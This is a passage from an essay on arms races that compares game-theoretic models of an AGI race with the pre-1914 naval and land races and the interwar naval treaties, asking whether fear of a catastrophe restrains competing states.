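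leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position is better. A player would rather lead than follow whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose the AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the prize is worth 50, each player would lose 200 in a disaster, and deployment costs 10. The leader can expect 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, and the follower −40. Each would rather lead than follow, although leading is worse than nobody deploying AGI. If each would lose 400 in a disaster instead, the leader can expect −50 and the follower −80, so leading is still better by 30. In both cases, any prize above 12.5 would trigger the race.

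Tan calls the range of prizes for which players race despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". It runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when a disaster does 200 in damage, and from 12.5 to 112.5 when it does 400. In this version of the model, a worse disaster doesn't change the prize at which players start racing, but it makes more races irrational for everyone involved. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) showed that when the winner takes everything, this region exists as long as there is any chance of a disaster.

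The prospect of a worse disaster can speed up the race if each side trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a disaster would do 200 units of harm, the lower risk makes leading worth an extra 20 units to this government. If it would do 400, leading is worth an extra 40. Tan therefore expects a frightening AI accident to do little to stop a race, and thinks it might even speed one up. However, an accident might also make a government less sure of its own engineers, which would weaken this reason to race.

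Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. In the first example, both players would get 0 if they waited, which beats the leader's −10. A player who trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too. If both can wait, the suicide region becomes a trust dilemma. Waiting would also give safety research more time. If safety improves at the rate that gives an 80 percent chance of safety after eight years, another four years would raise that chance to about 91 percent, and the leader could then expect a gain of about 18 instead of a loss of 10.

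A worse disaster can encourage restraint in this wider version of the game. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 200 from a disaster, deploying alone is worth 30, so each side would be tempted to betray a rival that waited. If the loss is 400, deploying alone is worth −10 and the temptation disappears. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon reached a similar conclusion with an earlier RAND model, in which states can settle on mutual restraint if the harm from an AI disaster would exceed the gain from moving first. Tan replies that this describes the choice before a race starts, whereas his players are already racing and assume their rival will press on. On his assumptions, no disaster is bad enough to stop players who believe that.

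### When pausing becomes the best reply

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, each of two states either races to superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to make its AI completely safe. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If there is a disaster, both states lose *C*.

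Suppose the two states are equally capable and each values victory at 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 percent. If a disaster is as bad as victory is good, racing is worth about 0.57, so the state will race. If a disaster is twice as bad, racing is worth only 0.45, so the state will keep to a mutual pause, though it would still race if its rival did. Pausing is the best choice regardless of what the rival does only if a disaster is about nine times as bad as victory is good.

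Their equations give the following thresholds for equally matched states.

| Assumptions | Cost at which a mutual pause holds | Cost at which pausing is always best |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30 percent of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but uncertainty about the technology is twice as high | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A large gap between the states can also lead the laggard to race while the leader pauses. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning an even contest, it should pause whatever its rival does once the loss from a disaster exceeds about 1.4. But the laggard will keep racing until that loss reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also found that a hostile and capable laggard may cut corners to overtake the leader.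 In their model, greater enmity between rivals either raised the risk of disaster or left it unchanged.

Roussel and colleagues get a different result from Tan because a state that pauses in their model can still win. Against an equally capable rival that races, it has an 18 percent chance of finishing first with a completely safe AI. The worse a disaster would be, the more that chance is worth. If the chance were zero, pausing would be worth −0.15*C* and racing 0.425 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is the harm from a disaster. *C* would then cancel out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model.

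The disagreement is therefore about whether a state that slows down can still influence how the race ends. A leader with a comfortable margin probably can, because it might finish first anyway, but a laggard probably can't unless its restraint persuades the leader to slow down too. The paper's word "moratorium" is a little misleading, because a state that had stopped work on superintelligence could hardly build it first. The model better describes a state that proceeds slowly and carefully.

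Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be very harmful. They point to open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. This shows that officials had heard the warnings, but it is weak evidence of how much they would give up to avoid a disaster. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has since pursued "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

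### Whether war resembles the ruin in these models

The disaster in both models hurts every state, no matter who caused it. War can be different, because a state can choose to attack only rivals that race. Tan draws the same contrast with nuclear deterrence, in which the threat of retaliation applies only to the state that strikes first.

In the first example of Tan's model, any prize above 12.5 is enough to start the race. If racing also brings a 30 percent chance of a war that would cost the racing state 100, while waiting brings no risk of war, the prize must exceed 50 to start the race. If the war would cost 200, the prize must exceed 87.5. A costlier war therefore restrains the race in this case.

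But waiting may also lead to war. A state that falls behind might have to attack its rival's project as a last resort, or the rival might attack once it is strong enough. If waiting brings a 25 percent chance of the war that costs 100, only the five-percentage-point difference in risk between racing and waiting counts, and the trigger falls back to 18.75. If leaders think weakness invites attack, they will see waiting as more dangerous than racing, and a costlier war will make them race sooner. Fear has this effect in Richardson's model too.

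Fear of war therefore slows a race only if leaders believe that racing makes war more likely than holding back does. Supporters of MAIM want to create that belief by threatening projects that exceed a certain limit. An accidental war between automated forces would be more like Tan's disaster, because both sides would suffer whoever started it, and the risk would remain if only one side held back.

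An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, overlooks this difference. It applies the suicide region to deterrence and concludes that mutual assured destruction "is no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition" of the AGI race. That fairly describes the danger from runaway AI, but nuclear destruction depends on a rival's decision to retaliate, and the threat still matters as long as the racing state's cities are exposed. The essay's conclusion holds only if nobody can punish the racing state before it wins or retaliate afterwards. Supporters of MAIM argue that rivals would not have to wait until the race was over, and Fearon doubts that AI would let the winner escape retaliation.

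The essay also assumes that the loser would lose its sovereignty. In Tan's equations, if the loser kept 40 percent of the prize, the trigger in the first example would rise from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan therefore proposes treaties to share the benefits of AGI. In the same example, the winner would have to give up about 44 percent to remove the suicide region completely. Such a promise faces Fearon's commitment problem, but a loser with a secure second-strike capability could keep its territory and independence without relying on a promise.

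### Whether a faster race would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long wait before AGI arrives. In her chapter of a volume by her and her colleagues, she argues that governments will spend these years unsure of their rivals' capabilities and red lines. They may then assume the worst, as the United States and the Soviet Union often did between 1945 and 1962. A faster race would shorten this period, and governments would be less likely to miscalculate if they could follow each other's progress. She suggests publishing test results and tracking the computing power each side uses. She hopes that once AGI exists, rivals will use it to simulate crises and see how the other side might interpret a blockade or sanctions.

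Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the next chapter of the same volume that the speed itself is dangerous and that competition tempts companies and governments to neglect safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting a few days to a few weeks with new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He accepts that better procedures partly explain this change. His evidence comes from companies, but he expects armed forces to face the same pressure, because the disadvantage of being more cautious than their rivals will come to seem intolerable.

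Brundage also fears that speed will cause wars. Automated forces could react to each other so quickly that a conflict escalates before any leader understands it, much as trading programs caused the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. A government might also strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways to communicate, but he thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

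Most of the benefits Kreps describes come from transparency, which doesn't require speed. She admits that a government that opened up while its rival stayed secretive could put itself at a disadvantage, and that China might see secrecy as an advantage. A faster race would probably make this problem worse, and it would leave less time to agree on the shared procedures she wants for handling AI errors in a crisis. Her timetable also looks doubtful. She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that AI would do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to his forecast, so the long wait that worries her may not happen, even if no one tries to speed up the race.

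Transparency has limits near the end of a race. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm rivals while both are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time to work on safety. But a state that sees that its rival is about to reach AGI may rush out an unsafe system. Better information can prevent a war or a sprint that starts from a mistake, but it can't reassure a state that correctly believes it is about to lose.

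Brundage instead proposes that governments agree on minimum safety and security standards and on ways to check that others follow them. Violators could lose access to advanced chips or face trade sanctions, and in extreme cases a coalition could threaten military action. He distinguishes this from preemptive war because governments would know in advance which rules they must not break. The punishment would also fall mainly on the violator, so it might slow a race that fear of a shared disaster would not slow.

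## Before 1914: warnings of ruin, a naval race and a war

Brundage wants governments to agree on limits before competition makes caution seem intolerable. European governments faced a similar choice at the end of the nineteenth century, when well-known writers were warning that a war between great powers would ruin everyone in it. The governments knew of these warnings but kept arming. They avoided a general war in one crisis after another, but in 1914 they began one that killed more than nine million soldiers.

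### Bloch's forecast and the Hague Conference

Ivan Bloch was a Warsaw banker and railway builder who had taught himself military science. *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), the English abridgement of his six-volume study, starts with the new magazine rifles, which fired faster and further than the old ones and used smokeless powder that no longer revealed the marksman's position. Bloch also reported a suspiciously exact estimate that French artillery was at least 116 times deadlier than in 1870. He concluded, correctly, that men who crossed open ground would die in huge numbers, so both armies would dig trenches and neither would be able to advance.

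Bloch thought that hunger and bankruptcy would then decide the war. The main continental powers would have to feed and supply about ten million men, which he estimated would cost roughly £4 million a day, while trade stopped and farms and factories lost their workers. He expected revolution to follow. The Spectator noted in an 1899 review of the book that he stressed these economic and social dangers even more than the weapons. He accepted that governments could start such a war but thought it would be suicidal.

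Bloch was right about the trenches, the stalemate and the revolutions. His main mistake was to underestimate how long governments could keep fighting. They kept the war going for more than four years by borrowing, printing money and rationing food.

In 1899 Tsar Nicholas II brought 26 countries together at The Hague to discuss peace and disarmament. Eurozine's *Overcoming war* describes Bloch as the conference's intellectual father, but the tsar also hoped to avoid an expensive race in quick-firing field guns. The delegates agreed on rules for land warfare and set up a voluntary court of arbitration. They banned expanding bullets and poison-gas shells and, for five years, dropping explosives from balloons. They set no limits on armies, navies or military budgets, agreeing only that limits were desirable and that governments should study the question. A second conference in 1907 repeated this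 advice. Governments had restricted a few weapons they hardly relied on, but not the rifles, guns and battleships that worried Bloch.

### What Norman Angell argued

Shortly before the First World War, the English journalist Norman Angell called war irrational, as World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* points out. He is widely misremembered as saying that it had become impossible.

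Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable. The wealth of an industrial country consisted largely of credit, contracts and working businesses, and an invader who tried to seize it would destroy it. If German soldiers looted the Bank of England, the panic would ruin German banks and merchants who depended on London. If Germany annexed a province instead, the inhabitants would keep their farms and shops, and the average German would be no richer. Angell also noted that investors trusted weak countries more than strong ones. Belgium's 3 percent bonds traded at 96 when Germany's traded at 82. This was weak evidence, because Belgium's safety depended on the great powers that had guaranteed its neutrality, and one of them invaded it in 1914.

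Angell opposed any cut in the British military budget as long as other governments believed that conquest was profitable. When the First Balkan War broke out in 1912, critics said it proved him wrong. He printed one such attack at the front of *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* (1912) and replied that he had called the profit from war an illusion, not the danger of it.

His argument is much stronger against a government that fights to get richer than against one that fears for its safety.

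### The naval race

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office, wanted a fleet that would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. He got the Reichstag, the German parliament, to pass navy laws in 1898 and 1900. According to Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), Tirpitz aimed for about two large German warships to every three British ones. That would give Germany a real chance in a defensive battle in the North Sea, and he thought Britain would make concessions rather than risk such a battle. Tirpitz joined an arms race because he expected the cost of war to restrain Britain.

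In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a faster battleship with ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four. It made all existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, welcomed this because British shipyards could build replacements faster than anyone else's. Germany responded that year with a plan to start three large ships a year, and in 1908 it raised the number to four a year for the next four years. In 1909 the British public became convinced that Germany was secretly building even faster. The Admiralty wanted six new dreadnoughts and ministers who hoped to save money offered four, but the government eventually ordered eight.

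The German figures in the table are those the First Lord of the Admiralty gave Parliament in 1911, from Hansard's *German Naval Expenditure*. The British figures are from Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*. The two budgets do not cover quite the same things, since the British one includes pensions, for example.

| Financial year | German navy (£ million) | British navy (£ million) | British spending as a multiple of German |
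|---|---|---|---|
| 1907–08 | 14.2 | 31.3 | 2.2 |
| 1908–09 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.0 |
| 1909–10 | 19.7 | 35.7 | 1.8 |
| 1910–11 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 1.9 |
| 1911–12 | 22.0 | 44.4 | 2.0 |

German spending had been only £12.0 million in 1906–07. It grew by 16 to 20 percent a year until 1909–10, then by 8 percent and finally by 4 percent. Germany narrowed the gap with Britain in the early years, but by 1912 Britain had regained most of the lead it had lost.

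When war came, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers (faster ships with big guns but thinner armour) in service or under construction. Germany had 26, only four short of the number Tirpitz's ratio required. But Tirpitz was wrong to expect concessions from Britain, which instead outspent Germany and settled its old quarrels with France and Russia.

Britain could also have attacked the German fleet before it grew. Tirpitz expected a "danger zone", a period when his fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself. Fisher privately suggested to King Edward VII that the Royal Navy destroy the fleet in harbour. In 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said publicly that the navy would strike before the other side had read the declaration of war in the newspapers. His speech alarmed Germans, but Germany kept building and Britain did not attack.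 This is some evidence against the idea that fear of attack deters a bid for dominance, but it is not strong, because the British government never adopted the threat as policy.

### Why the naval race slackened

Germany began to run short of money first. The price of a German battleship rose from 24 million marks for ships launched in 1902–03 to 45 million for the last ones finished in time for the war. Eric Dorn Brose, in 1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, explains that the German national government could tax only consumption until 1913 and had to borrow to pay for half of its new dreadnoughts. Britain already had an income tax, and its 1909 "People's Budget" raised taxes on the rich to pay for battleships and pensions.

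The German army then took priority. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco, which France was taking over, and the crisis that followed convinced many Germans that a European war was close. The fleet had been little use in pressuring France. That winter the government decided to spend on soldiers instead of ships, and the shipbuilding budget fell by 15 percent after 1911. The number of large ships started each year fell from four to two, as the 1908 law had scheduled. Tirpitz had hoped to prevent that drop, but in 1913 the chancellor and the treasury blocked his plan to build faster.

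Fear of war played a part, but Germany responded by moving money from battleships to the army, not by arming less. Its leaders feared a war with France and Russia, in which battleships would not help much.

Attempts to negotiate a limit failed. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912, the Germans wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral in a continental war. Britain refused, because Germany might then defeat France and Russia and become too strong to resist. Bönker thinks such talks never had a chance, and regards later proposals for a "naval holiday", a year without new ships, as propaganda. Both governments wanted to save money, but neither would accept a limit that might weaken it in a war.

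Argentina and Chile reached a more successful agreement in 1902. They had been close to war over their border, but agreed to freeze orders for large warships and reduce their fleets. The expense was straining both countries, especially Chile, and they had to pay foreign shipyards in foreign currency. Britain was also willing to mediate. Nobody had comparable influence over Britain and Germany, which built their own ships.

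### The race on land and the fear of Russia

The land arms race had more to do with the outbreak of war than the naval race did. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, calculates that military spending by the six European great powers rose about 50 percent between 1908 and 1913, mainly because of spending on armies. New technology mattered less on land than at sea. Governments were mostly trying to train more men and get them to the frontier faster.

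Russia's recovery prompted much of this. Its defeat by Japan in 1905 and the revolution that followed had left it too weak to threaten anyone in Europe. After 1909 good harvests filled the treasury, and in 1910 the government reorganised the army so that it could mobilise faster. Germany passed a law in 1912 to enlarge its army, and a second law for a much larger increase in 1913, after the First Balkan War had strengthened Russia's ally Serbia. According to Brose, German army spending rose 50 percent, from £52.1 million in 1912 to £78.3 million in 1913. France responded by keeping its conscripts for three years instead of two, which raised its peacetime army to 850,000 men, compared with Germany's 811,000.

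German generals worried most about Russia's military plans. Russia's "Great Programme", approved in the summer of 1914, was to enlarge its peacetime army by about 45 percent, to nearly 1.9 million men, by 1917. A railway agreement with France would also let Russia move its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 percent faster by 1917 or 1918. Germany planned to defeat France before the Russian army was ready and then turn east. That plan might no longer work if Russia could mobilise much faster.

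Germany would have found it hard to keep up. It had paid for the 1913 law with a one-off wealth tax that passed only with Socialist votes. In May 1914 the chief of the General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, asked for still more troops but could not get them. "We are ready—the sooner, the better for us," he said at the beginning of June. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, even though Russia was likely to intervene, and by early August all the great powers of Europe except Italy were at war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later admitted that "in a way it was a preventative war". His generals had told him that Germany could still fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later.

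This fits the bargaining model's account of preventive war well, since German leaders expected a large and rapid shift in their odds of winning and had no way to hold Russia to a promise. Bethmann's later testimony should be read with some caution, because a defeated statesman has reason to say he fought from fear rather than ambition. But Moltke and others said much the same before the war.

But a state that expects to fall behind does not always attack. In 1887 Moltke's uncle, who then held the same post, urged a preventive war against Russia. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, refused with the emperor's support and argued that rearmament could keep the peace. The generals also doubted that they could win quickly, because France had fortified its border and Russia was so large. The arms race of those years ended without a war. Stevenson therefore treats the later race as necessary for the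 war of 1914 and important to its timing, but not as a full explanation. He notes that even in the spring of 1914, German leaders were considering new railways and fortresses as another way to protect their position.

### Did leaders expect a short, cheap war?

If German leaders expected to win in a few weeks, their decision to go to war is weak evidence about whether the prospect of a ruinous war deters governments, because they didn't expect one. Many scholars used to explain 1914 in roughly this way. Van Evera (1984), a leading proponent of this view, argued that European generals were convinced that attackers had the advantage and planned for quick, decisive victories. In the war itself, machine guns and trenches gave defenders the advantage.

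Keir Lieber rejects this account. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007), he uses newly available German evidence to argue that German leaders understood modern weapons and knew the war would almost certainly be long and bloody. He thinks they provoked it anyway because they wanted to dominate Europe.

The evidence on Moltke favours Lieber. 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* reports that German officers disagreed about whether the war could be short, and that Moltke eventually became convinced it would be long. Years earlier, he had told the Kaiser to expect a long and exhausting struggle between whole peoples. At the end of July 1914, he warned Bethmann that the war would set back European civilisation for decades.

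Germany's preparations are harder to reconcile with Lieber's account. It had not stockpiled enough food or nitrates (which it imported to make explosives and fertiliser) for a long war against Britain's navy. Within months of the war's start, its army was short of shells, as were the other armies.

One explanation is that German planners feared a long war but did not know how to win one against a richer and more populous alliance. Alfred von Schlieffen, Moltke's predecessor, believed that an industrial economy could not survive years of fighting. Bloch shared this belief and concluded that states should settle their disputes by arbitration, whereas Schlieffen concluded that Germany had to beat France within weeks. Fear of economic ruin thus helped persuade German planners that they had to attack quickly, which made war more likely in a crisis because the plan left little time for diplomacy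 once Russia mobilised.

German leaders seem to have hoped for a short war without counting on one. If so, 1914 is quite strong evidence against relying on the cost of war alone as a restraint. Lieber also denies that Germany attacked because it feared that its enemies would move first. He may be right, but that would rule out only a preemptive motive. Fear of what Russia would be able to do in 1917 could still explain why Germany was willing to fight in 1914.

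### Does 1914 refute the claim that trade keeps the peace?

Britain and Germany were important trading partners before the war. People who doubt that trade prevents war often treat 1914 as the decisive example.

Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, disagree. They point out that the war began in eastern Europe, where Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia had weaker economic ties. The western powers, whose economies were closely connected, had quarrelled repeatedly, including twice over Morocco, but had generally settled their disputes without bloodshed. Alliances then spread the war to the west. To make their commitments believable, the western powers had tied themselves to partners that had less to lose from fighting. On this view, the war resulted from too little interdependence in the east, rather than from a general failure of interdependence to prevent war.

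This explanation accounts well for where the war started, but less well for why it spread. Germany had one of the most connected economies in the world and supplied nearly half of Russia's imports in 1913, so the two countries had a great deal of trade to lose. But Germany's leaders had their own reasons for wanting a war sooner rather than later.

Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney defended the link between trade and peace in another way. They argued that the period before 1914 was less liberal than it looks, because cheap transport increased trade even as many governments raised tariffs. On their account, open markets help to keep the peace, and the volume of trade is a poor guide to how far governments favour them.

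Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* that interdependence can cause either peace or war, depending on what leaders expect. In an H-Diplo reviewer's summary, leaders worry about future access to vital markets, and their efforts to secure it can bring them into conflict. If Germany expected its rivals to shut it out of markets and raw materials, the trade it enjoyed in 1914 would not have restrained it much. Gartzke objects that this argument is less new than it seems. Trade can deter a war only if the war would destroy that trade, so any argument about the trade a government stands to lose is already about the future. The objection seems right, but Copeland's point still helps to explain why high levels of trade in 1913 did not guarantee peace in 1914.

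Economic ties also gave governments new ways to hurt each other. The British Admiralty had a plan to paralyse Germany's trade and finance in a war, and the prime minister and foreign secretary knew about it. Mulligan (2026) argues in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace* that leaders gradually militarised economic interdependence through arms build-ups, colonial wars and ultimatums. He thinks none of them wanted a general war, which is hard to reconcile with Lieber's claim that Germany deliberately provoked one.

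Great powers that traded with each other went to war in 1914, so trade doesn't make such wars impossible. Testing the more modest claim that trade makes war less likely requires statistical evidence, because a single war can't settle it.

### Why restraint failed in 1914

The great powers avoided a general war for more than forty years, partly through luck and partly because governments backed down in crises. In 1905 the French premier dismissed his foreign minister rather than resist German demands over Morocco. In 1909 Russia accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, largely because its army was in no condition to fight. Both governments knew that war would be costly, but they gave way mainly because they expected to lose.

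This restraint did not last. Each crisis that ended peacefully gave at least one country a reason to arm for the next one. Russia, for example, felt humiliated in 1909 and rearmed so that it would not have to back down again. By 1912 French generals were increasingly confident that France and Russia together could win, and they told the Russians so. In July 1914 the French and Russian governments were prepared to fight because they had grown stronger. The German government was also prepared to fight, because it expected its relative strength to decline.

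Fear of war did even less to restrain the race itself. Governments slowed down when they ran out of money, lost a vote in parliament or needed the money for a different weapon. The conferences at The Hague produced no limits on the main forces, and the talks between Britain and Germany broke down over what would happen if there were a war. Angell thought that war would ruin everyone and that Britain should keep building battleships. These views were consistent, because he could not rely on other governments to agree that war would be ruinous.

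But the governments of 1914 could still hope to win. Bloch had described a war that would exhaust both sides, but a general could imagine avoiding it with a better plan or a faster railway. No government had to assume that an enemy it had beaten in every battle could still destroy its cities. Fearon's case for restraint between nuclear powers depends on the enemy having that ability, so the outbreak of war in 1914 does not refute it. The outbreak does count against the purely economic argument about a war over Taiwan, because that argument is much closer to Bloch's and Angell's.

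## From 1919 to 1945: naval treaties, rearmament and a second war

Before 1914, some governments ignored Bloch's forecast of what an industrial war between great powers would be like. After 1918 every government knew, yet within 21 years most of them were fighting another such war. The period between the wars is therefore a harder test of the idea that the cost of war restrains governments.

Broadberry and Harrison (2005), in *The Economics of World War I*, put military deaths at 9.4 million. Germany lost 2.0 million men, Russia 1.8 million and France 1.3 million. The French dead were more than 7 percent of France's population aged 15 to 49. France also lost about 60 percent of its domestic capital, such as buildings and machinery. By 1918 output was 18 percent below its 1913 level in Germany, 27 percent below in Austria and 36 percent below in France. Britain increased its output but had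 to give up nearly a quarter of its overseas investments. Germany lost only 3 percent of its domestic capital, because most of the fighting took place elsewhere, but the victors then demanded reparations worth 52 percent of its pre-war capital.

Broadberry and Harrison write that some governments concluded from this that peace was better than war, while others thought the lesson was "to wage war again, only better".

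### The Washington Naval Treaty

The first arms race after the war was between three of the victors. In 1916 the US Congress had authorised a navy as strong as any in the world. Japan was planning eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain had cancelled three large ships at the end of the war, hoping the United States would slow down too, but the Americans kept building.

In December 1920, British Prime Minister David Lloyd George warned that a naval race with the United States would bring the same tension as the race with Germany had before 1914 (quoted by the historian John Maurer in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). Fear of another war made his government want a limit on both sides, but it still decided that winter to build more battleships rather than fall behind if it could not get an agreement.

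In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. He also proposed that nobody build new ones for ten years. The resulting treaty, signed in February 1922, set a ratio of 5:5:3 between the United States, Britain and Japan for capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). The limits below come from the treaty's text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), and the figures for tonnage given up come from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

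| Country | Capital ship limit (tons) | Aircraft carrier limit (tons) | Capital ship tonnage given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 415,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | – |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | – |

The treaty had no inspections, but cheating on the number of battleships would have been very difficult. It listed by name every capital ship that each navy could keep, 18 for the United States, 22 for Britain and 10 for Japan. Each navy had to make its surplus ships unfit for war within six months by removing the guns and other essential equipment, and to finish scrapping them within eighteen. The US Navy's intelligence office had shrunk to 42 people by 1920, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, but a new battleship took years to build in one of a few large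 shipyards, where foreign naval officers and journalists could usually find out about it. This made the treaty's limits much easier to check than limits on AI would be.

Countries could hide a ship's weight more easily than its existence. Naval Gazing (2019) reports extensive cheating under the later naval treaties, but a battleship somewhat over the weight limit mattered much less than a secret fleet would have. After Japan left the treaty system, it built the battleship Yamato behind screens, and American intelligence badly underestimated its size.

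The limits also made it harder for Japan and the United States to attack each other. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (Nakatani, 2021) explains that Japanese naval planners thought they needed at least 70 percent of the American fleet's strength to defeat it in the western Pacific. American planners had made a similar calculation, so they insisted on limiting Japan to 60 percent. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. Without these bases, the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan, and Japan's smaller fleet was unlikely to threaten the American coast.

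### Did governments fear war or the bill?

All three governments wanted to save money. Warships Research's *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022), drawing on a report sent to the Dutch naval staff, puts the army and navy's share of Japan's 1921–22 budget at 49 percent. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, and even newspapers that usually supported the navy demanded cuts. In the United States, President Warren Harding faced a public and a Congress with little interest in more battleships.

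The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz concluded that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because these pressures would have stopped the race anyway. Maurer disagrees. Britain expected to build at least eight new capital ships, and the United States could have finished three of its battleships within about 18 months. Harding told a journalist that the United States would race if the other powers rejected his offer. Previous negotiations had failed even though money was already short. Maurer thinks the conference came just in time, because another year of building might have brought the ships too close to completion for politicians to scrap them.

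Fear of war probably mattered most in Japan. The head of its delegation, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a ratio that many of his officers thought would lose them a war. He told them that Japan needed good relations with the United States as well as sound finances, and he regarded avoiding war with America as the essence of national defence. In Britain and the United States, the evidence for financial and political motives is stronger than the evidence that anyone expected war soon. But financial motives are hard to separate from fear of war, since the last war had caused much of the shortage of money. Britain, for example, owed American lenders a huge sum.

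The talks succeeded partly because the powers settled some of their political disputes at the same time. The 1912 talks between Britain and Germany had broken down over such a dispute. In Washington, Britain gave up its alliance with Japan, which had worried the Americans, and all three powers promised to respect each other's Pacific islands. They also joined six other countries in a treaty on China, although it had no means of enforcement.

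### Cruisers, the London treaty and Japan's departure

The treaty limited cruisers, the next largest warships, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit their number. Naval Gazing (2018) explains that Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to protect its empire's shipping, far more than the United States or Japan wanted. France blocked limits on submarines. Navies soon began building cruisers up to the size limit, and Japan and France used cruisers and submarines to make up for their smaller battleship allowances.

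None of the three navies built the much larger battleships they had been planning, and Maurer considers the new cruiser race far cheaper and less provocative than the one it replaced. It therefore seems too harsh for Arms Control Wonk to call the ten-year naval holiday a "fiction" because of the cruiser race.

A conference in Geneva failed in 1927 because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. They compromised in London in 1930, when the three main naval powers limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. Japan was allowed the same tonnage as the United States in submarines, about 70 percent as much in destroyers and light cruisers, and 60 percent as much in heavy cruisers. All five powers also agreed not to start building new battleships before 1937, with a few exceptions. France and Italy did not accept the limits on smaller ships.

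Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted these terms over the objections of Japan's naval staff. An ultranationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. In September 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which therefore expired at the end of 1936.

Fear of war and a shortage of money helped produce the naval limits of 1922 but did not preserve them in the 1930s. The Great Depression gave Japan more reason to save money, but it also weakened the politicians who had argued that Japan could prosper through trade and cooperation. Once Japan's leaders wanted to expand in China, limits that protected the existing order in Asia were no longer useful to them.

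Critics later blamed the treaties for leaving the United States unprepared for the Second World War. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in London, replied that Congress and the president, with public support, had stopped the navy from building. The United States had not built up to the treaty limits, and in 1936 it did not plan to reach them until 1942.

### Britain's fear of bombing

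In the 1920s and 1930s, British officials expected the next war to begin with a "knock-out blow" from the air that might force Britain to surrender within weeks. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the British official history, describes how they estimated the damage. German aircraft had dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the First World War, killing 1,413 people and injuring about 3,400. That was 16 casualties per ton overall, but London suffered 52 per ton in night raids and 121 in its only two daytime raids. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on an estimate of 50 casualties per ton for crowded cities, a third of them deaths.

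Officials kept multiplying this number by ever larger forecasts of the bombs that Germany could drop. The forecast rose from 150 tons a day in 1934 to 644 in 1937 and 700 in 1939, with a possible 3,500 tons on the first day. In 1937 a government committee assumed that a 60-day attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million, which is the result of 600 tons a day at 50 casualties per ton. *The Expected Consequences*, another chapter of the official history, says that by then most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number 50 had come from. A group of psychiatrists expected three mental casualties for every physical one, and in April 1939 the government sent local authorities a million burial forms.

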